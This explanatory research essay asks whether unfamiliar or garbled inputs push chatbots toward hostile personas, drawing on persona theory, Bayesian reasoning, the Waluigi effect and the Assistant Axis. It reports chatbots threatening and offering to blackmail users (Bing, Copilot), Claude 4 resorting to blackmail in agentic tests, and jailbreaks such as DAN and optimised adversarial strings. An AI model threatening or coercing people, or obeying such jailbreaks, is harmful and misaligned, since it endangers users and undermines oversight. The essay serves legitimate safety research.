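# Do unfamiliar inputs push language models towards hostile or dark characters?

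## What counts as an unfamiliar input and what counts as a dark character

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, and within days some of them posted threats it had sent them. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, the chatbot called Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published what looked like its internal rules, "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It wrote to the philosophy professor Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you".

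Chatbots of this kind run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Users and researchers have since collected many more cases of hostile, despairing or sinister output, often after broken text, strange strings or very odd conversations. The question is whether unfamiliar input systematically pushes models towards hostile or dark characters, or whether it only weakens the helpful character that developers trained and so makes many other characters more likely to appear, some of them dark.

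The Bing case has more than one possible explanation. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, says the problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and offers two causes. Very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model at times reflects the user's tone. Confusion would be an effect of unfamiliar input, but mirroring would not, since a hostile enough user could provoke a threat in a short, ordinary quarrel. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies malicious AI personas, suggests that the threats involved how models represent characters and how training carries over to situations it did not include.

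### Base models, post-training and the Assistant

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which has no default personality. To predict well, it has to estimate what sort of speaker would have produced the text so far, and it can continue a sermon as readily as a forum quarrel. A character, or persona, is the speaker that a model's text implies, including that speaker's traits, aims and manner. The model's pretraining prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to different characters and events as a result of pretraining alone.

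A base model makes a poor assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is given "What's the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, then have people rank competing replies and train the model to produce replies like those ranked higher. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do the ranking for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining. They call the resulting default character the Assistant.

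Whether an input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, depends on the training stage, because pretraining and post-training use different data. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in a fixed format, with markers that open the user's turn and the Assistant's turn. A plain sentence without those markers is common in pretraining data but unfamiliar in post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers, and the model continued it as if it were part of a programming notebook's data file. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use, it responded with the continuation of a Python script.

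In both cases the model stopped responding as the Assistant and wrote computer code with nothing menacing in it. Marks and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that a model can stop acting as the Assistant without producing anything sinister. Post-training also has some effect outside the chat format. When the same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a recipe for anthrax, again without chat markers, it changed the subject every time.

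Two quantities therefore need separate measurement. Loss of the Assistant is a fall in the probability that the model is playing the Assistant, whatever replaces it. Tilt towards the negative is a rise in the share of dark characters among the non-Assistant ones, compared with a fair baseline. If we set aside cases where the Assistant itself turns dark, the chance of a dark character in response to an input x is a product:

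P(dark | x) = P(not Assistant | x) × P(dark | not Assistant, x)

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the Assistant answers 99% of ordinary requests, and a tenth of the characters that answer the rest are dark. One reply in 1,000 is then dark. If an unfamiliar input cuts the Assistant's share to 60% and a tenth of the other characters are still dark, dark replies rise to 40 in 1,000. That is a fortyfold increase, even though the characters that replace the Assistant are no more likely to be dark than before. Anyone who counted only the dark replies would mistake this increase for a shift towards dark characters in particular.

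### The kinds of unfamiliar input

The most unfamiliar input is a glitch token, a text unit that is in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in pretraining, so the model handles it erratically. Broken text is less unfamiliar. Digits in place of letters, a Cyrillic letter in place of a similar-looking Latin one, or invisible characters inside a word can all split known words into odd pieces, but such text is common on the web, and a base model has been trained on some of it.

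Random noise, meaning characters or tokens drawn by chance, carries no message. It can still resemble pretraining data such as passwords, encoded files and corrupted pages.

Optimised nonsense strings look like noise, but a search program produces them by altering a string piece by piece until it makes a chosen reply more likely. The search is guided by the model's gradients (numbers that indicate how a change in the input would shift the output). In 2023, Zou and colleagues used this method to find strings that got models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant has become more compliant. They guess that the string exploits a bug in the model and garbles its performance of the character, much as drink might garble an actor's.

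In an unusual conversation, the sentences are normal but the course of the conversation is odd. For example, the session runs for hours, the user rejects every answer, or there is a long exchange about whether the model is conscious. Pretraining data contains many human parallels for all of these, but post-training data may contain few.

An input can also be unfamiliar because safety training did not cover the situation, even if the text looks ordinary to a reader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. In tests that gave it tools and a fictional dilemma, Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues now think that this happened largely because of gaps in the safety training, and that the model fell back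 on its pretraining prior.

### Four outcomes

People who say a model is "going dark" can mean at least four different things. The replies below are invented examples of how a model might answer a badly scrambled question about a neighbour's padlock.

| Outcome | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | "Happy to help! Here are five ways to open your neighbour's padlock without a key." |
| Hostile speaker | "I know what you are planning, and I will make you regret it." |
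| Distress or self-contempt | "I can't read this. I can't do anything right. Please stop asking me." |
| Dark imagery | "The lock hung on the door of the house where the children had stopped singing." |

Harmful compliance means giving help that the model should have refused. The model can do this in a voice as friendly as the one in the table, so it may be a failure of the Assistant's judgement, but it is not evidence of a dark character. A negative-valence character is marked by hostility, cruelty, menace or despair. This includes the hostile speaker, and also the distressed speaker if the despair is more than a passing apology. Dark imagery is harder to classify, because a pleasant narrator can tell a ghost story, and one grim sentence is not enough to identify the narrator's character.

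### How researchers score replies, and what the scores miss

Most of this work relies on a judge model, a second language model that grades each reply against written instructions. The simplest way to grade harmful compliance is to check whether the model refused, but this is misleading on strange input. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sorted replies into four classes: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. Five small models gave harmful help in 22.87% of cases when the request was in plain English, and in 0.13% when the same requests were in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A refusal score would have counted this drop as a large gain in safety, but the models misunderstood 65.60% of the encoded requests. For example, one model answered a request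 about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce.

The four classes don't record which character the model is speaking as, so a recipe for tomato sauce and an unprompted threat could both count as comprehension failures. Maddula also checked the judge against a human reader, and the two agreed on 93% of a random sample. They agreed least often on whether replies to some of the strangest inputs, those with digit-for-letter spelling, encoded text or a mixture of alterations, were safe or simply confused.

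*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) has a judge rate how "evil" a reply is from 0 to 100, based on whether it seeks to harm or manipulate people out of malice and hatred. The judge labels outright refusals instead of scoring them. A high score is good evidence of a hostile character, but a low score doesn't rule out a dark one, because a despairing or coldly indifferent character shows little malice and should score near zero.

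*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measures distress by having a judge rate frustration from 0 to 10, where 10 is complete incoherent breakdown. A second judge re-scored 260 replies; 78% of its ratings fell within one point of the first judge's, and the two sets correlated at 0.79. A reply that apologises for repeatedly failing to find a solution and offers to go through the problem again scores only 1 or 2, so only the higher scores are much evidence of a dark character. The scale also doesn't measure whether the model is still speaking as the Assistant, and a model whose apologies turn into despair may never have left that role. Soligo and colleagues worry that training could teach a model to stop expressing distress while something like it persists inside, which no score based on output would detect.

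Classifiers are smaller, faster programs that sort text into categories. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes classifiers that flag harmful material, such as violence, self-harm, graphic content and hateful speech, in searches, prompts and replies. A toxicity classifier flags abusive language. Tools like these are the natural way to count dark imagery, but they classify content without assessing the character of the speaker. They may flag a gruesome poem that a user requested, but might not have flagged the message to von Hagen, which praised his talents, said the chatbot did not want to harm him, and closed with a smiley.

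Internal probes measure the model's activity while it writes, rather than the text it produces. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in that activity that measures how close the model is to its default character, the Assistant. A kindly bard and a vengeful ghost can both be far from the Assistant, so detecting a tilt towards dark characters requires a probe for darkness itself. Marks and colleagues describe two candidates from 2025. Chen and colleagues found a direction for "evil", which breaks down into finer parts such as insults and psychological manipulation. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. This feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so such a probe may activate when a model merely quotes a villain. Probes also require access to a model's internals,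 which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

### What "systematically" requires

Striking anecdotes have misled researchers before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares recent claims about scheming AI with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would turn up by chance. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

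The Bing transcripts have the same weakness. Microsoft was testing with people in 169 countries, and users posted the conversations that alarmed them, with no count of the uneventful ones. Microsoft later distinguished stress-testing, which finds instances of harm, from systematic measurement, which gives a rate. To measure the rate, it simulated conversations and had GPT-4 label them, refining the guidelines until the labels largely agreed with human ones. But its staff wrote the templates to cover conversations that could end in harmful content, so the rate applies to risky conversations and not to merely odd ones. Optimised strings are the clearest case of this problem. A search program kept them because of their effects, so they cannot represent strange strings in general.

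A rate also needs a baseline other than zero, because, as Soligo and colleagues point out, some negative emotion may be a fitting response to a hostile user. For the tilt, the baseline is the share of dark characters among the non-Assistant ones on familiar input, which is hard to estimate. On the invented figures above, 1,000 ordinary requests would yield ten non-Assistant replies, one of them dark, and that is far too few. Researchers can draw a much larger sample or take the baseline from the base model, where the Assistant is not the default. The two baselines may differ, so a tilt measured against one may disappear against the other.

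Testing the effect of unfamiliarity requires familiar and unfamiliar inputs that are otherwise the same. Maddula's design comes close, putting each of 300 requests into seven forms, including plain English and encoded text. The five models gave 1,500 replies to the plain requests, and 343 of those replies contained harmful help. When the same model received the same request in encoded form, it misunderstood in 299 of those 343 cases and responded safely in only 34. All 300 requests are harmful, however, and Maddula acknowledges that without harmless ones the test cannot distinguish trouble with reading from effects specific to harmful requests. A test for dark characters would especially need harmless requests, such as a scrambled cake recipe, because their content could not explain a threatening reply.

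Other prompts describe the hostile character that the model then plays. In February 2024, users found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot would demand worship and threaten torture if they complained about its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about a legal duty to worship it. Understanding AI describes the episode as a model playing a toxic personality. The prompt was unusual, but it also described the tyrant in advance. A fair control would be an equally odd prompt about a new name and a new law that didn't give the chatbot power over the user.

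## How a model infers who is speaking, and what it does when the text tells it little

The prompt that led Copilot to speak as a tyrant had first described the tyrant. A model given a scrambled cake recipe has no such description to follow, but it still has to continue in some voice. It may treat the scrambling as evidence about the speaker, so the voice would depend on the kinds of documents where such text usually appears. Or the scrambled text may affect the model's calculations so little that the output drifts towards an average of the training data. These two possibilities lead to different expectations about hostile characters.

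### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues gave the fullest account of the idea that text is evidence about the speaker in the persona selection model, published in February 2026. They compare a language model to an author who can portray real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. The Assistant is the character that post-training develops. On this view, asking what sort of person the Assistant is helps predict what a chatbot will do.

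Some of their evidence is behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Pretraining text includes many human shopkeepers who could truthfully say something similar. There is also evidence from inside the models. In 2025, Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that fewer than 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained one.

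Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025. Janus was writing about base models, which in janus's account don't favor any side in the stories they produce, and will write the hero's death as readily as the hero's victory if the text so far points that way.

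In the strictest form of the theory, post-training only gives the model more evidence, with each training example raising the probability of the kinds of character who would have replied that way. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, they wrote a user's message that would give the model a dice puzzle if a coin landed heads, and ask it for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the base model stayed near 50%.

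The Assistant's preferences affected the user's words in that test, even though the Assistant was not the speaker. If post-training also changes other characters in this way, the characters that replace the Assistant in a finished chatbot may be milder than those of the base model. Comparing the chatbot with the base model would then understate any shift towards negative characters.

Others suspect that the model has inscrutable goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional alien creature. If it is right, very unfamiliar input could make the model stop playing the Assistant and reveal something that is not a character from the pretraining text. They count the model's behaviour outside the chat format as evidence against strong versions of this view, because it usually resembles a base model's and shows no consistent goal.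 But they are unsure how complete their own theory is, and whether it will still hold as developers put more effort into post-training.

### The theory as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work back from evidence to its likely source. For characters it reads:

P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

P(character) is the prior, the probability of the character before the text arrives. In a chatbot, post-training has made it very high for the Assistant. P(text | character) is the likelihood, meaning how probable this text is in a conversation or document where that character speaks next. The character need not have written the text. A user's message is evidence about who will answer it, much as a knock at the door is evidence about who is outside. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to": to get probabilities, multiply the two terms for each character and divide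 by the sum over all characters. The model's output is then a weighted blend of what the characters would say:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | character, text) × P(character | text), summed over characters

Take some invented figures. Before the text arrives, the Assistant has a probability of 98%, other benign characters 1.5% between them, and hostile characters 0.5%. Four strange texts then have these effects:

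| Strange text | Assistant | Other benign | Hostile | Hostile share of non-Assistant characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Equally likely under all three | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 25% |
| B. 100 times less likely under the Assistant than under the rest | 33% | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| C. As B, but 4 times likelier under hostile than under other benign characters | 22% | 33% | 45% | 57% |
| D. As B, but 4 times less likely under hostile than under other benign characters | 38% | 58% | 5% | 8% |

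Text A doesn't change the probability of any character, however rare the text is. A string that nobody has typed before has a tiny likelihood under every character, but if it is equally tiny for all of them, it cancels out in the division. Unfamiliarity alone therefore has no effect under Bayes' rule. A text changes the probabilities only if it is more likely to come before one character than another.

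With text B, the Assistant's weight falls from 98 to 0.98 while the others keep their 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each by the total of 2.98 gives the percentages in the table. Hostile output rises more than thirtyfold, but benign characters still outnumber hostile ones three to one, so the rise comes entirely from the Assistant's loss of weight. Only text C shifts the balance towards hostile characters. Text D shows that counting hostile replies can mislead. It favours benign characters over hostile ones, yet hostile output still rises almost tenfold because the Assistant's weight has fallen.

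The odds of a hostile character against another benign one make the point more generally:

P(hostile | text) / P(benign | text) = [P(text | hostile) / P(text | benign)] × [P(hostile) / P(benign)]

The Assistant does not appear anywhere in this equation. However thoroughly an input displaces the Assistant, that says nothing about a tilt.

### How closely models follow the rule

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this kind of updating on five dark or bleak characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They filled a conversation with up to 128 questions about whether the speaker would make a certain statement, each with the yes or no that the character would give. Then they measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,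 a small chat model from Meta, was to answer the next question in character. For one character against all alternatives, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log odds after the text = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In their version, each new example adds less to the last term than the one before, so N examples count as N^(1−α), where α is fitted to the data. Converting log odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, so the model's answers barely change at first, change quickly around the 50% mark, and then level off. On data held out from the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues could also move the whole curve by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. This behaved like a change in the prior.

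The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose characters that models pick up quickly, and many changes that start slowly and then speed up look like an S-curve. It is still good evidence that models accumulate evidence about a speaker, which would explain why a chatbot might behave well for many turns and then change abruptly. But it doesn't show how models respond to garbled text, because the examples stated the dark character's opinions outright and so were, by design, text that character would be likely to produce.

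*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a method for reading a model's weighting of three characters from its internal activity. As statements by one character accumulated, the weight on that character rose, reaching 0.96 on average. But the paper notes that a pretrained model has no known prior over characters, so researchers cannot compare its weighting with the correct Bayesian answer.

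Some evidence suggests that models start by assuming the Assistant is speaking. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as various characters, then asked the model, in its ordinary Assistant role, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. When the model read another character's text while in the Assistant role, it assigned the text low probability at first and higher probability as the text went on, as we would expect if it were gradually updating away from the Assistant. G. acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

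In the same experiments, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries when G. generated them at ordinary settings. Its confidence fell sharply for summaries generated at a temperature of 2.5 or more, where word choice becomes so random that sentences stop making sense. So the model treats incoherent text as unlikely to come from the Assistant, even when it does. That fits text B, but the model was only asked whether it had written the summaries, so the result doesn't show who else it might think wrote them.

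All this assumes that the model can still tell its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on harmful data can damage this ability. Models trained this way gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they filled in questionnaires in character. In one of them, Qwen3-235B, the differences between characters also took up fewer internal dimensions. Training caused this damage, but some strange prompts may have a similar effect, as Marks and colleagues suspect of optimised nonsense strings. If so, the output may be a failed attempt to play the Assistant rather than a different character that the text favoured.

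### Why strange text might point to a villain

Unfamiliar input would tilt a model towards hostile characters only if strange text were more common around them than around benign ones. Fiction offers the best reason to expect this. In horror and science fiction, garbled text usually precedes a threat. For example, radio static may come just before a voice that should not be there, or a ship's computer may start dropping letters shortly before it seals the airlock. Plots also need conflict, and a machine that malfunctions harmlessly until someone repairs it provides little. A model that treats a broken message as the start of a story could therefore reasonably predict trouble. A chatbot also has the role of an AI, and fiction contains many sinister AIs.

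Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is in effect writing a story in which the Assistant starts out sincerely helpful and slowly becomes corrupt, with a plot like that of the television series *Breaking Bad*. The character has no plan to turn bad, so studying its personality at the start would not reveal the danger. The researchers are unsure whether models work this way.

The case against rests on the fact that most broken text is not fiction. The web is full of scanning errors, wrongly encoded pages, server logs, spam and mistyped messages. The people around such text are mostly harmless, and often there is no speaker. In the examples above, the odd inputs that made Claude stop acting as the Assistant led it to write code, not ghost stories. If this dull material outweighs the horror, strange text is more like D than C.

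A researcher with an open pretraining corpus could investigate this by sampling passages of broken text and classifying whoever speaks next. The answer probably depends on the type of damage. A run of wrongly encoded characters suggests a faulty web page, while speech that decays letter by letter mid-dialogue suggests a story. So if the narrative argument is right, the tilt towards hostile or dark characters should be stronger where the damage looks like a speaker breaking down, and weak or absent where it looks like a damaged file.

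### The Waluigi effect

In 2023 Cleo Nardo gave a more specific argument for expecting villains, and named it after Waluigi, the disreputable counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. As *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* restates it, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. One reason given is that specifying a polite, honest and well-informed character takes a great deal of information, but specifying the same character with the opposite traits takes very little more. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the *Waluigi effect* also lists the "Evil All Along" twist among the causes, since it is common in fiction and so in training text.

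The most important asymmetry here is that a nasty line is stronger evidence about the speaker than a kind one, because a villain can act nice for as long as it is useful, while a nice character rarely acts like a villain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disguised villain says something nasty in one line out of ten and a nice character does so in one line out of 1,000. A single nasty line then multiplies the odds that the speaker is the villain rather than the nice character by 100. A kind line multiplies them by 0.9/0.999, which lowers them by only about a tenth, so it takes about 44 kind lines to cancel out one nasty one.

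Nardo concluded that the change would be hard to reverse, and that a long enough conversation would end with the chatbot playing the villain. The evidence was the Bing transcripts, in which the chatbot became rude and stayed that way. Users had selected these transcripts because they were alarming, so they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot recovers.

Readers soon found a flaw in the claim about long conversations. If a nice character always says A, a villain says A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start, then every A doubles the odds in favour of the nice character. After ten As, the villain's probability is 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever hearing a B is 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because that was the chance of having a villain to begin with. If the model can only take account of the last ten lines, though, the villain's probability never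 falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will turn up eventually. If the villain then keeps saying B, the model is stuck in that character. Nardo accepted that the change was not inevitable, and added that a model can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

The size of the asymmetry is also open to dispute. Good characters in fiction sometimes say nasty things, as gruff heroes and double agents do. If they do so in one line out of 100 instead of one in 1,000, 24 kind lines are enough to cancel out a nasty one. Developers can reduce the asymmetry further by training on conversations in which the Assistant slips and then corrects itself. One early user of ChatGPT reported that it gave a single forbidden answer and then went back to normal, though this was not a rigorous test. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that training for a property does not make its opposite easier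 to bring out when the property is simple and both are already present in the data.

Another difficulty is that the villain may not be very dark. The wiki entry on the *Waluigi effect* counts most jailbreaks as examples, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that users wrote to get ChatGPT to ignore its rules. DAN was a cheerful rebel that usually misbehaved by complying with harmful requests, and it had little in common with the character that threatened von Hagen.

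The Waluigi argument also applies only after a nasty line, which unfamiliar text doesn't itself provide. Such text could still matter indirectly. Suppose an input like B brings out a hostile character in 17% of first replies, with no tilt towards hostility. If the hostile characters then persist while the benign ones soon give way to the Assistant, hostile characters will make up a growing share of the non-Assistant ones as the conversation continues. Researchers who test only first replies would miss this. If they test only long transcripts, they would find a tilt and might wrongly attribute it to the strange input rather than to the model's own first hostile reply.

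### Falling back on the average

The other main idea comes from research on neural networks in general. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, challenged the common belief that networks behave erratically far from their training data. They found that predictions often converge on a single value, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input:

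a* = argmin over a of E[loss(a, y)]

Here y is the correct output, E is the average over the training data, and a* is the fixed answer that makes the average loss smallest. What this answer looks like depends on the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. If the outputs in the training data have the average distribution p and the network always gives the distribution q, its expected loss is:

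−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) does not depend on q, and KL(p‖q), a measure of how far q is from p, is zero only when the two are the same. The best constant guess is therefore the average output distribution.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with three loss functions, then tested them on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as sketches in place of photographs. They measured the difference by how well a separate small network could distinguish the two kinds of data. The better it did, the closer the main networks' predictions came to the best constant guess. The researchers traced the mechanism in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The signal from an unfamiliar input shrank as it passed through the layers, so the network's fixed internal constants dominated the output, and those constants encoded something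 close to the best constant guess.

Nearly all of this work was on images. The only text model was DistilBERT, a small network that classified Amazon reviews. The pattern also failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are designed to cause errors. Optimised nonsense strings are adversarial inputs, so there is no reason to expect them to produce an average reply.

It isn't obvious what "the average" would mean for a chatbot. The more plausible reading is that the model ignores the strange input but still responds to the chat markers and its own words, so it falls back on an average Assistant reply, which is polite. If the strange input also weakens the effect of the markers, the fallback is closer to an average web page, where hostile speakers are as common as they were in pretraining. On a literal reading, the model would ignore all context and predict each token from word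 frequencies alone. This would produce a stream of commas and "the", which has no character and could not form a fluent threat, because each word of a threat depends on the words before it.

This is more compatible with Bayes' rule than it seems. When a text is equally likely under every character, as in A, each character keeps its prior probability, so the blended output is the average output. The dispute is over whether a model treats strange text as uninformative and stays with the average, or treats it as evidence for a particular character.

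Post-training can also change what the model falls back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers to questions the base model found hard were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions that it found easy, the fine-tuned model favoured the right letter. The harder the questions got, the closer it came to choosing B half the time and C the other half. In a second test, they labelled hard trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of difficulty, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on how unfamiliar the question was.

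Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four letters earned −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions if declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined if doing so scored zero. The rewards thus determined which default the model learned for hard cases.

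This implies that unfamiliar inputs do not inherently push a model towards hostility or any other emotional tone. If developers train a model to respond to hard inputs by courteously admitting confusion, it should become more uniformly courteous as inputs get stranger. A model without such training may behave differently. However, the experiments covered only questions that resembled those in the later training and were unfamiliar only because the base model lacked the knowledge. Kang and colleagues did not examine inputs unlike anything in that later training, for which they say models tend to produce nonsense.

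### Repetition, invention and pretraining text

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what language models write when they run out of knowledge. In their main test, they gave models from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families 95 prompts that each began a list of 25 items when far fewer existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They then classified every item the models listed as correct, invented or repeated.

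The fallbacks came in a consistent order. Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones, and those with more pretraining or instruction training, invented more. Within a single list, models usually gave the correct items first, then inventions, then repetitions. When Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models about people who did not exist, invented items made up about 15% of answers in models with under a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones. The pattern persisted when the prompt no longer asked for 25 items. Sampling words more randomly reduced repetition but increased invention. Ivgi and colleagues also describe a fallback between invention and repetition, which they call degenerate text. It keeps a fixed pattern and varies the details, like a list of web addresses that differ by one letter.

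None of these fallbacks is hostile. But the classification covered only whether facts were true and new, not tone, so it would have treated a bitter list of invented colours the same as a cheerful one. The prompts were also in ordinary English. The results show that uncertainty about facts leads to these fallbacks rather than hostility, at least in these older models, but they don't show what uncertainty about the speaker does.

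Repetition can also displace the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Nasr and colleagues (2023), who asked a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times. Eventually the output broke down into text that resembled pretraining data. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the Assistant breaking down and the model reverting to producing plausible text that is not in the Assistant's voice. The Assistant was clearly lost here, and a sample of pretraining text replaced it, as the averaging account would predict. Ivgi and colleagues looked for verbatim training text in the outputs from their own experiments and found none. They suggest that such text comes from out-of-distribution inputs and not from gaps in factual knowledge, so a strange prompt and a hard question may lead to different fallbacks even in the same model.

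Researchers could test these accounts by scrambling a recipe, a customer complaint and a spaceship's log a little more at each step. If models fall back on an average, the replies to the three texts should become more alike, and the share of hostile speakers should settle at the same level for all three. If models treat the damage as a clue, the scrambled log should produce more hostile speakers than an intact log, but the scrambled recipe should not produce more than an intact recipe, until the scrambling is so heavy that nothing distinguishes the log from the recipe. If the Waluigi effect is at work, returning to clean text after a reply has turned hostile should not bring the Assistant back quickly.

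## Which characters lie away from the Assistant, and how conversations lead there

When an input weakens the Assistant without describing a replacement, the outcome depends on which other characters the model can play. Lu and colleagues, who found the Assistant Axis, mapped those characters inside three openly available chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then tracked each model's position on the map during simulated conversations.

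### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers first drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, including ordinary people, such as a gamer and an editor, and stranger speakers, such as an oracle and a hive. For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. Each model then answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the speaker viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic should answer differently. The researchers also collected 1,200 replies from each model as its ordinary self.

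A judge model picked out the replies in which the model played the role fully, without mentioning that it was an AI, and those in which it played the role only in part. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over every token of these replies. The activity at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, so the average gives the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some roles had separate positions for full and partial role-play, giving between 377 and 463 positions per model.

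The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining spread, and so on. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first direction was much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and the model's default Assistant character was only 3% of the way in from that end. On the other leading directions, the Assistant was much nearer the middle.

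Because the main direction seemed to measure likeness to the Assistant, Lu and colleagues gave the Assistant Axis a simpler definition:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity over all fully played roles

This axis pointed in roughly the same direction as the first component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. By this definition, the axis runs between a single character and the average of all the others on the list.

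The map leaves out most of the variation in the models' activity on ordinary chat replies, since its components covered only between 19.4% and 33.6% of it. A score on an English axis could also misplace a reply in Chinese. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.62 between the Chinese and English axes, the lowest for any language with plentiful training data.

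### The characters at the far end

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The table lists the five roles and five traits furthest from the Assistant along the main direction of each map.

| Model | Roles | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
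| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

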